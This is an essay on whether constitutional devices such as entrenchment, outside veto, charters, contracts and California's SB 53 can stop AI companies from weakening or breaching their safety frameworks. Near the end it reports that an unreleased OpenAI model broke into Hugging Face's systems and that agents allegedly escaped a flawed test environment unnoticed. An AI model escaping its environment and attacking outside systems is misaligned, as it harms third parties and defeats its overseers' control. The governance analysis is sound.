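# Where the comparison between companies and states breaks down: judging constitutional models for AI safety commitments

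## What AI companies would borrow from constitutions

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when one of its models reaches them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted a similar policy within months. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at an international summit in Seoul to write such policies. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that first proposed the idea.

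AI companies write their own safety policies and can rewrite them. Some critics therefore want the companies to make their safety commitments hard to change, as constitutions do with the basic rules of a state. Whether this would work depends on how far a company can bind itself the way a state does.

### What a framework contains and who can change it

Most frameworks consist of conditional promises. The company sets a capability threshold, tests its models against it, and promises to add safeguards or stop if a model crosses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two threshold levels. At the "High" level for biology and chemistry, a model can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, a model can, for instance, enable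 an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. METR found conditions for stopping release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for stopping development in eight. All twelve had provisions for updating the policy.

Anthropic's procedure shows that the power to change a framework can lie close to the people it restrains. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July 8), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board of directors then approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that should eventually choose a majority of the board. Because the trustees are only consulted, the board can go ahead over their objections. The policy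 does require the trustees' approval for the choice of outside reviewers and for any report on the company's risks in which the case for going ahead rests largely on the dangers that rivals' models already pose. On the text alone, however, the board could remove those approval powers after consulting the trustees.

Anthropic commits to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to logging the differences. Outsiders can therefore see every change, but they are not guaranteed time to object.

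At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. So in both companies, the executives whose plans a commitment might interrupt have a large part in deciding what it requires.

### Revision and breach

A company can go back on a safety commitment by revision, which weakens the text through the permitted procedure, or by breach, which violates the text as it stands. Changes that clarify or strengthen a framework are neither, and some of Anthropic's changes did this, including the one in April 2026 that gave the trustees a say over outside reviewers.

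One episode at Anthropic involved both a breach and a revision. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and, on the page where Anthropic (2026) records changes to it, listed a few cases in which it had fallen short of the full letter of the requirements. In one, a small breach, it completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. The new version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic's reasons are plausible. It thought the short interval produced rushed tests of lower quality, and it judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Still, the company extended a deadline it had missed, and evaluations that would have been a month or two late under the old rule would have complied with the new one.

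A company can also weaken a commitment by revising it, without breaching it first. OpenAI once said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 update to its framework left room for releasing even a model it rated a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

The distinction between breaching a commitment and revising it matters when designing protections, because most of the mechanisms that companies build deal with breach. Anthropic lets staff report suspected noncompliance anonymously, updates its board on the reports every quarter, and plans to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. These measures all compare the company's conduct with the current text, so they would not flag a revision to that text. Constitutions have had longer to deal with lawful change.

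### Entrenchment and its devices

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. The standard example is the amendment procedure of the United States constitution. Congress can pass or repeal an ordinary federal law by a simple majority in each house, with the president's signature. A constitutional amendment needs a proposal from two-thirds of each house, or from a convention requested by two-thirds of the state legislatures, and then ratification by three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50. The states have ratified only 27 amendments since the constitution took effect in 1789.

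State ratification probably does more than the high voting thresholds to make the US Constitution hard to amend. Members of Congress who regret a constitutional rule have to persuade state legislatures that they neither appoint nor pay, and thirteen unwilling states can block the change. Anthropic's board does not have to persuade any comparable outside body to change the company's commitments.

A constitutional device is a particular means of entrenchment, and the list below also takes in the arrangements that give entrenched rules their effect.

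- A supermajority vote requires more than a bare majority, such as two-thirds, to change a rule.
- A second body's consent gives a veto to people who do not answer to those proposing the change, as the American states have over amendments.
- A delay with a repeated vote makes the proposers wait and decide again, and in Sweden a general election must fall between the two votes.
- A referendum puts the change to the people who live under the constitution.
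- An unamendable clause places a rule beyond lawful change altogether, as the German constitution does with the protection of human dignity.
- A time-limited clause protects a rule until a fixed date, as the American constitution did until 1808 with Congress's inability to ban the import of slaves.
- Independent review lets judges whom the government cannot dismiss at will set aside acts that conflict with the constitution.
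- A division of powers has separate bodies make, apply and interpret the rules, so that none of them can do all of it alone.

The first six devices make a constitution harder to revise but do little about an official who ignores it. Independent review addresses such violations and also supports the other devices, since without it a legislature could leave the constitution unchanged and pass ordinary laws that contradict it.

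### The case for borrowing them

The argument for the analogy starts from a problem that rulers and companies share. A promise is easy to make before it has to be kept, but once keeping it becomes burdensome, whoever made it has reasons to undo it. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) illustrates this with the English Crown, drawing on an account by Douglass North and Barry Weingast. Before 1688 the Crown often manipulated or broke the terms of its loans, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. After the revolution of 1688–89, major changes in taxes or loan terms needed Parliament's assent, Parliament undertook to fund the state, and a king who defied it faced a credible threat of removal. The arrangement became self-enforcing: those in power obeyed the rules without an outside enforcer because breaking them would have left them worse off. The Crown lost some freedom, but the state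 could borrow more easily.

A safety framework puts a company in a similar position. Executives may publish one years before a model has the dangerous capability it covers. When a model nears the threshold, the executives who have to keep the promise know what it requires, which may be months without a new product while rivals sell theirs. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause development without adequate safeguards. At the time, it expected the next levels of the policy to be very hard to meet alone. Anthropic (2026) explained that it chose to restructure the policy before its models reached those levels.

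OpenAI has come even closer to its own limit. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had determined that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI was to halt development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company was therefore redrafting a rule just as the rule was about to apply to it, which is the situation constitutional devices are meant to handle. The timing does not prove that OpenAI meant to weaken the framework, since the 2025 version left those safeguards to be worked out later and some rewriting was due anyway.

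A company may also know more later than it did when it made a commitment. Anthropic found its preset thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. A two-thirds rule would obstruct a correction based on new knowledge as much as a retreat made under commercial pressure. Requiring a second body's consent is more promising, because it leaves the judgement to people who do not share the company's motive for retreat, provided they understand the technical question.

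*The Enlightened Absolutists* argues that AI companies need more than their existing boards, shareholders and legal duties, because a developer with a decisive lead in AI might be able to outmanoeuvre the lawsuits, regulators and competitors that a badly behaved drug company faces. On this argument, the constraints have to be in place before a developer gains that capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that ordinary corporate governance "is unlikely to be up to the task of governing AI companies". The argument depends on a forecast about how powerful AI systems will become, but a reader who doubts the forecast can still accept that ordinary corporate governance exists mainly to protect shareholders, while safety commitments mainly protect other people.

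Anthropic also publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from them and which it uses in training (McMullan and Frazier, 2026, *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*). It governs the models' behaviour but does not bind the company, because Anthropic writes it, interprets it and can change it at will.

### Four differences to test

The analogy could fail in several places. In a company, markets and investors fill the role that citizens fill in a state, since directors answer to investors and depend on customers for revenue. People whom a safety commitment protects but who are not the company's investors, staff or customers have no vote. Competition also gives directors a respectable reason to retreat from the commitment. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards,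 the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Governments make a similar argument in wartime, but an AI company can make it at any time.

Owners can also sell a company, merge it into another or dissolve it, which seldom happens to states, and a rule written in the company's own documents may not survive the change. *The Enlightened Absolutists* asks what would happen to Anthropic's values after a stock-market flotation, a hostile takeover or a change of leadership. It compares the company with Frederick the Great, the tolerant and philosophical king of eighteenth-century Prussia, whose successors did not share his principles.

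It is also unclear who enforces a company's promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so the state can act on breaches. But OpenAI responds to the law with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet baseline legal requirements. It keeps its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. The law may therefore not cover breaches of the more ambitious documents.

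The speed of technological change is another problem. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. When the company wrote the first version, language models were essentially chat programs. By the third major version, they could browse the web, run code and act over many steps. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to determine how much its models help with biological work, but found that more capable models were available by the time such studies finished. If an entrenched rule took as long to change as the US Constitution, it could end up describing models no longer in use.

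These differences suggest an order in which to examine a proposed protection, since a bad answer early on can make the later questions idle.

1. How far the company resembles a state, given who controls it and whom it can harm.
2. Who could enforce the commitment against the company, and whether they could act on a revision as well as a breach.
3. Whether the commitment could enforce itself if nobody outside can.
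4. Who has acted together in the past when AI companies changed course.
5. Whether people who object can restrain the company by leaving it or by staying and pressing for change.
6. What a sale, merger, conversion or closure would do to the commitment.
7. Whether detailed rules or general principles would last longer as the technology changes.
8. How companies have rewritten their frameworks before, and whether they have let commitments lapse while leaving the text alone.

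The choice among supermajorities, vetoes and unamendable clauses comes after these, because requiring a two-thirds vote of the board offers little protection if a buyer can replace the board.

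## Deciding how far a company resembles a state

Lawyers and political theorists compared companies with states long before anyone wrote an AI safety framework. In *Little Republics*, González-Ricoy (2021) notes that the English East India Company and the modern constitutional republics were both modelled on the medieval chartered town, and that the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone called corporations "little republics". Companies today cannot imprison people or wage war, as the East India Company could, but their managers still command, supervise and punish their workers.

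The theories that grew out of this comparison differ over who counts as a member of a company. This matters because safety commitments mostly protect outside beneficiaries, people who are not the company's investors, staff or customers. A weapon that someone built with a model's help could kill people who had never heard of the model's developer. Each theory should therefore be judged on what it would require of an AI developer and on whether it would give outside beneficiaries any standing, meaning a recognised right to be heard or to object.

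### A republic of shareholders

For several decades the dominant theory in corporate law has treated a company as a "nexus of contracts", a bundle of private bargains among investors, managers, workers and suppliers. Stephen Bottomley, an Australian legal scholar, thinks this leaves too much out. In *The constitutional corporation*, he argues that companies are decision-making organisations in which process and structure matter, and that shareholders should be active members of them. This view is called corporate constitutionalism. *Corporate Constitutionalism*, Corbett and Spender's (2009) review of the book, sets out his three principles.

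- Accountability means that a company separates its decision-making powers, so that several people or bodies can check one another.
- Deliberation means that decisions come out of open and genuine discussion, which turns individual interests into a collective judgement.
- Contestability means that members can effectively challenge a decision that does not track their interests, whether in court, by questioning directors or by calling a general meeting.

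On these principles, the executive who wants to release a model would not also decide whether the release complies with the safety framework. The board would hear objections to any proposal to weaken the framework before it voted, and members could force it to reconsider. Anthropic's duty to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust provides some deliberation but much less accountability.

Corbett and Spender doubt that Bottomley's checks amount to a separation of powers, because the independent chairs, auditors and protected whistleblowers he relies on seem to the reviewers mostly to manage risk for the company. The same doubt applies to AI developers. An internal safety team may make the company less likely to break its rules but have no power over what the rules are. Bottomley's principles also concern only how a company decides, so a board that debated openly and then voted to drop a commitment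 would satisfy them.

This theory does little for outside beneficiaries. Bottomley took the idea of contestability from the republican philosopher Philip Pettit, who wanted people in every part of a community to be able to object. Bottomley gives that power only to shareholders, because he thinks managers are too committed to putting shareholders first to accept a bigger change. Everyone else depends on shareholders to take up their concerns.

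The evidence that shareholders will do so is mixed. Corbett and Spender cite a survey in which 61 per cent of French institutional investors had tried socially responsible investment in 2007, up from 48 per cent a year earlier. They also recall that the Australian Shareholders Association criticised companies for pledging money without approval to relief efforts after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Shareholders who object to a charitable donation are unlikely to defend a safety commitment that could cost the company months of revenue.

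### A body that the state charters

In *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), the American political theorist David Ciepley argues that government grants corporations both their legal personhood and their internal governing authority, and he calls them "franchise governments". He does not regard them as simply public, though, because private investors organise and finance them. His *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property* adds that legal entities own most of the means of production in a modern economy. An AI developer's models therefore belong to the company, and its investors own shares.

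A company receives these powers through its charter, the certificate of incorporation, which is its highest internal legal document. Ciepley argues that a state that grants the power to govern can reasonably attach conditions to it. For example, the state could refuse to charter an AI developer that made no safety commitments, or require public consent before the developer removed a commitment.

A company looks more like a chartered town than a sovereign state, because the state's law outranks any rules the company writes for itself, whereas nothing in domestic law outranks a national constitution. The state can enforce a company's commitments, but it can also override them.

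This theory gives outside beneficiaries standing as citizens of the state that grants the charter, but that standing is weak in practice. American states now charter almost any business that files the right papers and pays the fee, and they ask little about its purpose. Ciepley gives a good argument that a state may demand safety terms, but somebody still has to persuade a legislature to demand them, and people in other countries cannot vote for its members.

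### Workers as citizens

The best-known argument from the resemblance between companies and states is for workplace democracy. In 1985 the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it is also justified in governing businesses. González-Ricoy (2014), in *Firms, States, and Democracy*, reconstructs this argument in three steps. The first is to identify the features of a state that are enough to justify democracy there, such as officials' power over citizens. The second is to show that businesses share those features, and the third is to check that no other difference between states and businesses undermines the conclusion.

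The argument is most effective against familiar objections to giving workers a vote. If a lack of expertise disqualified workers from governing a company, it would also disqualify many citizens from voting. If only the people who supply capital should govern a company, then the people who pay the most tax would have a claim to govern the country.

Some economists deny that managers have any authority. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz compared telling an employee to type a letter with a customer telling a grocer to sell them a particular brand of tuna, since either side can end the relationship. González-Ricoy answers that a worker who quits has to leave the firm, while a boss who dismisses a worker stays in charge of the firm. A related argument is that workers can leave a job more easily than citizens can leave a country, but he points out that people can also leave a town fairly easily,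 and mayors still need checks.

Another reply is that companies are subject to higher law, and that workers already have a say as citizens because they help elect the legislators who regulate companies. González-Ricoy gives two answers.

1. Voters could democratically install an all-powerful president for life, and the presidency would still be undemocratic.
2. A democratic national government does not make town elections pointless, because a mayor keeps some discretion within national law, and so does a chief executive.

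An AI developer's discretion is wide. Even under California's law, the developers themselves decide which capabilities count as too dangerous.

Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras defended the analogy between companies and states against its main objections in 2016. In *Democratizing the Corporation*, Ferreras (2023) used it to design a company with two chambers, one elected by investors and the other by workers. Top management would need a majority in both chambers to set the firm's rules, and the chambers would jointly appoint the managers and could remove them. At an AI developer, workers' representatives could then veto a weaker safety framework. German codetermination gives workers less power. In larger companies they elect half of the supervisory board, but the investors' side chooses the chair, who can break ties.

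In *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory*, Fleurbaey identifies a risk of gridlock between the two chambers. Gridlock would make sound safety commitments harder to abandon, but it would make mistaken ones just as hard to correct.

Workers might not use their veto on behalf of strangers. Ferreras reserves the second chamber for workers because the firm governs them, whereas it only affects customers and neighbours. Those groups would influence firms by electing governments that regulate them, though a firm could also set up bodies to consult these groups. She expects workers to know these groups' interests and often to live in the same communities. That is reasonable for a factory that pollutes a river, but less so for a company whose model might help someone start a pandemic on another continent, especially if its staff hold shares that gain value with each release.

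Worker control also does not settle who counts as a member. *Migration and demos in the democratic firm* (2023), which draws on a case study of a worker-owned company, argues that such firms face their own political questions about membership and about workers who move across their boundaries.

In his earlier article, González-Ricoy considers the broader principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. He observes that this would give all of a company's stakeholders a say, just as it would give foreigners a say in the decisions of any state that affects them. He sets the point aside because it does not help the case for workplace democracy in particular.

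For safety commitments, the most important point in this literature is probably that outside beneficiaries stand to an AI company roughly as foreigners stand to a state. Constitutions do not usually let foreigners vote on amendments, so a company could copy a democratic constitution faithfully, with its workers or shareholders as the citizens, and still leave out the people its safety commitments protect.

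### Constitutions without a state

Societal constitutionalism is the theory that spheres of society other than the state, including companies, can develop constitutions of their own. The American sociologist David Sciulli named it in *Theory of Societal Constitutionalism* (1992). He feared that private organisations could drift towards authoritarian control even in countries with free elections. He saw a counterweight in collegial formations, his term for groups such as university faculties and professional associations, whose members deliberate as equals under shared rules of procedure. An AI developer that followed Sciulli would organise its safety evaluators as a collegial formation. They would decide by professional standards whether a model had crossed a threshold, and executives could not tell them what to conclude.

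Gunther Teubner, a German legal sociologist, developed the theory in *Constitutional Fragments* (2012). He argues that a body of rules becomes a constitution only when it includes rules for making rules and someone checks ordinary decisions against those higher rules. A safety framework meets part of this standard. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets out how the company may amend it, but the people who could stop a release for violating it are mostly the company's own executives and directors.

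Teubner also studied the codes of conduct that multinational companies adopt on matters such as labour and the environment. He concluded that companies limit themselves when outsiders press them through protest, bad publicity, the choices of consumers and investors, or the threat of legislation, rather than out of moral insight. International bodies help by publishing standards that have little legal force but that critics can measure companies against. For an AI developer, this means that a well-drafted framework matters less than whether outsiders can keep up the pressure after it is published.

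Anthropic is an awkward case for Teubner because it published the first safety framework when no law required one. He could point to public concern about AI, which was already high in 2023, but if general concern counts as pressure, it is hard to imagine a case that would refute him. His claim better fits what happened in 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, citing the behaviour of competitors, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop the revision.

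In Teubner's theory, outside beneficiaries can put pressure on a company but have no seat or vote in its decisions. Their influence depends on how well they organise. People who live beside a polluting factory know they are affected and can protest together. Future victims of an AI-assisted attack can't know in advance that they will be harmed, so campaigners, journalists and governments would have to press the company for them.

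### Enlightened absolutism and the missing public

In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, the Stanford political economist Andy Hall applies constitutional thought to AI companies, focusing on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Because the company alone controls that text, Hall calls it "enlightened absolutism, written down", meaning that the ruler has good values but nobody else can hold the ruler to them. He says a real constitution divides power, gives those in power reasons to comply, and outlasts the people who wrote it.

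As a first step, Hall proposes an external board of five to seven members with a contractual right to see safety evaluations, release decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review, by vote or after a petition from employees. The company could still rewrite the rule during the delay, so Hall also wants an amendment procedure that the company does not control alone.

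Hall does not think the enforcer has to be a government. He offers Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, as a model of a body that draws its power from a contract. Hall has helped design oversight at Meta and discloses that he earns consulting income there. One objection to the plan is that a company that binds itself alone may lose to its rivals. Hall suggests that Anthropic could promise to accept outside review, with authority to halt, once OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept the same.

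Outside beneficiaries would gain something under Hall's plan, because a board independent of the company could act before a release. But the board's only mandate would be to prevent an AI-enabled dictatorship, which might not cover a dangerous biological capability. Hall also does not explain who would choose the board's members.

That question of authorisation is central to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), an essay by Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, which appeared with the California Law Review. Abiri uses the term "political community deficit" to mean that no democratic body has the authority to determine the principles that govern AI behaviour. He separates transparency from legitimacy. Anthropic explains its intentions for Claude at length, but publishing a document does not make its writers accountable to the people it affects. His point extends to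 safety frameworks, since reading Anthropic's log of revisions gives an outsider no right to object.

Abiri argues that Anthropic has already shown that a more democratic method is feasible. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which experiments with public participation, to collect principles from a representative sample of about a thousand Americans. Roughly half of the resulting text overlapped with Anthropic's own, and it gave more weight to objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. A model that the researchers trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

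Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution does not mention this work. The experiment is good evidence that a company can consult the public without making its product much worse. It is weaker evidence about standing, because the participants could not insist on anything and a sample of Americans does not represent Claude's users in dozens of countries.

He wants public institutions to hold the authority instead, and suggests that citizens could help draft the texts that govern AI training. A recent dispute complicates this. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Abiri notes that Claude's constitution played no part, because Anthropic does not apply it to military deployments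 and the limits were contractual.

Abiri concludes that such questions should not depend on the moral fortitude of one chief executive. But the pressure to remove the limits came from a public institution, so a safety commitment may also have to withstand public authority. Abiri is thinking of legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, and his argument is stronger for those than for a defence ministry acting alone.

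American law also limits what a legislature could require of AI developers. McMullan and Frazier argue that a government that dictated the values in an AI constitution would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects companies' speech as well as individuals'. They expect rules about conduct and factual disclosure to be more likely to survive a legal challenge. On that reasoning, a law requiring a developer to stop at a certain capability would be easier to defend than one prescribing its models' values. Safety frameworks may therefore be easier to place under public control than model constitutions, because they mostly contain promises about conduct.

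### Who does the job

When judging a proposed protection, it is more useful to look at why the constitutional device behind it works than to settle how far companies in general resemble states. Independent state legislatures can reject an amendment to the US Constitution, for instance, but no body outside Anthropic's board can reject a change to the company's policy. A referendum works because the voters will live under the result. If a company asked its shareholders or staff to vote on weakening a safety commitment, most of the people the commitment protects would have no vote.

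The question to carry forward is therefore what job a device does in a state, and who does that job in the company.

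## Finding who can enforce a commitment against the company

Every constitutional device relies on someone who can make those in power follow it. A state has no authority above it to do this, but courts regularly enforce company charters. They do so at the request of shareholders, though, which leaves out most outside beneficiaries.

### The puzzle for states

Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a sovereign who makes the laws can repeal any law that troubles him, so "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the American legal scholar Daryl Levinson applies the point to modern constitutions. He asks why a popular president would respect a limit on his war powers when he and most of the country think the war is vital. Presidents have sometimes broken such limits, and Levinson wants to know why they don't do so whenever a limit gets in the way.

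Most lawyers would say that courts enforce the constitution. Levinson thinks this only moves the question, because judges command no troops and a president still has to choose to obey them. James Madison, the main designer of the US Constitution, expected written rights to be "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. He relied on the structure of government, hoping to give power to officials whose own interests would lead them to protect the constitution's values. But he never explained why a majority willing to override a right would leave that structure alone.

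Protecting a safety commitment with a trust or a special committee raises Madison's problem, because the trust or committee helps only if something stops the company's leaders from abolishing or ignoring it.

In a reply to Levinson, the legal scholar Josh Chafetz argues that morality explains part of the commitment, since people feel obliged to abide by what their community has decided. Some executives probably feel a similar obligation to a company's mission. But outsiders cannot check whether they do, and the next executives may not share it.

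Goldsmith and Levinson (2009), in *Law for States*, distinguish the law that governs states, both constitutional and international, from "ordinary domestic law", the statutes and court-made rules that apply to private actors. Ordinary domestic law works because the state's courts and police enforce it. The law that governs states is harder to enforce because no stronger body can step in when the state itself is the offender.

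A company is a private actor, so if a court orders it to cancel a share issue, the court can fine directors who refuse or jail them for contempt. But Hobbes's argument still applies to a company's power to revise its own rules. If the company is free to rewrite a rule and does so, the court will enforce the new version.

### Who can sue over a charter

Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, treats a charter as binding on the directors. In *Waggoner v. Laster* (1990), the state's Supreme Court refused to recognise extra voting rights that a board had attached to new preferred shares, because the charter had not authorised the board to grant them.

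A charter may contain very little to enforce, though. The Delaware Code lets a company state its purpose as any lawful activity. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company have gone further by becoming public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law balance investors' interests with a stated public purpose. The rules are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions. Under section 365, directors must balance three things:

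- the shareholders' financial interests
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the specific public benefit that the charter names

Outside beneficiaries belong to the second group, but section 365 provides that their interest does not give directors a duty to them. Directors must weigh their interests, but the beneficiaries cannot sue if directors fail to do so.

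Under Section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares can sue for enforcement. At a private company worth $500 billion, that means a stake of $10 billion. If the company's shares trade on a national stock exchange, a stake worth $2 million is enough.

Anthropic's planned stock-market listing would therefore let many more people sue. A well-funded campaign group could buy shares and bring a case on behalf of people who own none. It would have to buy them early, because Delaware law generally lets shareholders sue on a company's behalf only if they owned shares when the company made the disputed decision.

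Even a shareholder with enough shares to sue would probably lose, because section 365 protects directors. A director satisfies the balancing duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not normally count as a conflict of interest, so directors whose shares would gain from a release can vote on whether to allow it.

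Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the three interests has also not acted disloyally or in bad faith. Delaware companies commonly excuse their directors from paying damages for lesser breaches, so such a director would often owe none.

If a board voted to drop a safety threshold after reading a careful memo about competitors that had none, a plaintiff would have to show that no sensible person could have agreed with the decision. That would be hard to show, because many sensible people would agree with it. The public benefit form therefore offers little protection against a revision, or against a breach that the board had considered just as carefully.

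The form is more useful to directors who want to keep an expensive promise, because it gives them a defence against shareholders who would rather have the profit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

A company could strengthen the form by stating in its charter that failing to balance the three interests counts as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. Few boards are likely to volunteer for this. The law already requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The charter or bylaws could also require it to publish that report and have an independent body certify the company's performance.

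Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its corporate powers. This power fits Ciepley's view that the state grants companies their authority, but closing a company is too drastic a response to a missed evaluation or a weakened threshold.

### Where to put a commitment

Whether anyone can enforce a commitment often depends less on its wording than on the document it appears in. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 investor prospectus, but the words were not legally binding. The table shows the main places where an AI company could put a promise, with the typical position under American law for each. The exact terms of a charter, contract or undertaking can change that position.

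| Where the commitment is | Who can change it | Who can sue | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Executives | A state attorney general, if the statement was deceptive; sometimes customers who lost money through it | Court order to stop, repayment, and civil penalties if the state sues |
| Board policy | The board | Shareholders, if directors acted disloyally or in bad faith | Damages paid to the company, or a court order |
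| Bylaw | Shareholders, and the board too if the charter allows | Shareholders | Court order enforcing the bylaw |
| Charter | The board together with holders of a majority of the shares, or more if the charter requires it | Shareholders, with the 2 per cent rule for the balancing duty; the state in extreme cases | Court order undoing the act; rarely, loss of the charter |
| Contract | The parties together | The other party, and sometimes a person the contract was meant to benefit | Damages, sometimes an order to perform |
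| Undertaking to an attorney general | The company, with the attorney general's agreement | The attorney general | Court order, depending on the terms |
| Statute | The legislature | Whoever the statute names | Whatever the statute provides, often a civil penalty |

Safety frameworks are usually board policies that the company also publishes on its website. Board adoption gives weak protection against disloyal directors, and publication gives weak protection against deceptive statements, but neither stops the company from openly revising the framework.

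Moving a commitment into the charter stops executives from removing it on their own, but shareholders can still remove it, and a merger may also end it. A supermajority requirement would make removal harder, but shareholders who profit from a release might well reach two-thirds, and no one outside the company would have a say.

A contract is the strongest commitment a company can make without a government. It gives the other party a veto over changes, so the protection it offers depends mostly on who that party is. A non-profit that depends on the company for money could be persuaded to waive the promise, and a rival developer might waive it in return for a similar favour. Hall's proposed review board would need a contract that it could enforce with its own money and lawyers.

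Attorneys general do not need a financial stake in the company, and they answer to voters, but a company needs a reason to give them an undertaking. OpenAI gave undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025, because a charity controlled the business. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* quotes the two officials' earlier letter, which told OpenAI's board that the plan "is subject to review" to protect the non-profit's mission and beneficiaries. A company that had never been part of a charity would not have needed their approval on that ground.

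### What California's law covers

Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the text of its main section is in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*. The bill requires a framework that describes the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

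A developer may still revise its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law lists subjects the framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could replace a promise to halt development with a promise to consider halting, explain that its competitors had not halted, and still comply fully.

The 30 days may also run after the change takes effect, and the section does not specify which version the developer must follow in the meantime. Anthropic's rule on publishing new versions is stricter.

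Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". The claim is accurate if it means only that a company can't abandon its commitments quietly, since the company could still abandon them openly.

The duty to comply may not cover the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls "our voluntary safety policy". But the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company claimed to be following its voluntary policy and was not, the attorney general could sue over the claim.

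The law lets an official act for outside beneficiaries, but according to the National Law Review, it gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance. People who suffer harm might sue for negligence under ordinary law, but only after the injury the commitment was supposed to prevent.

Employees are a partial exception because whistleblowers can sue a developer that retaliates against them, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. But they can win only a court order and their lawyers' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). These remedies may save an employee's job, but they offer little to someone who has already left and lost valuable shares.

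### The first case against a frontier developer

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The lawsuit is the best evidence so far of what an outside enforcer can do, although no court has yet ruled on any of its claims.

The state opened an investigation and served a subpoena before it sued. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

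The allegation in California's suit that matters for safety commitments is that OpenAI assured the public it had robust monitoring and secure testing environments while failing "to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

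The two claims rest on older and more general laws than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers harm to a whole community. Because the Unfair Competition Law extends to unlawful practices of any kind, a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

The available remedies depend on which law a case is brought under. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. In the OpenAI case, California wants court orders to change the company's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, much less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

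The court order would probably matter most. If a judge required particular safeguards during testing, OpenAI could not drop them by revising its own documents, since only the court could change its order. But because the order would result from a lawsuit over a breach, it would cover only the practices at issue in the case and would come after the harm.

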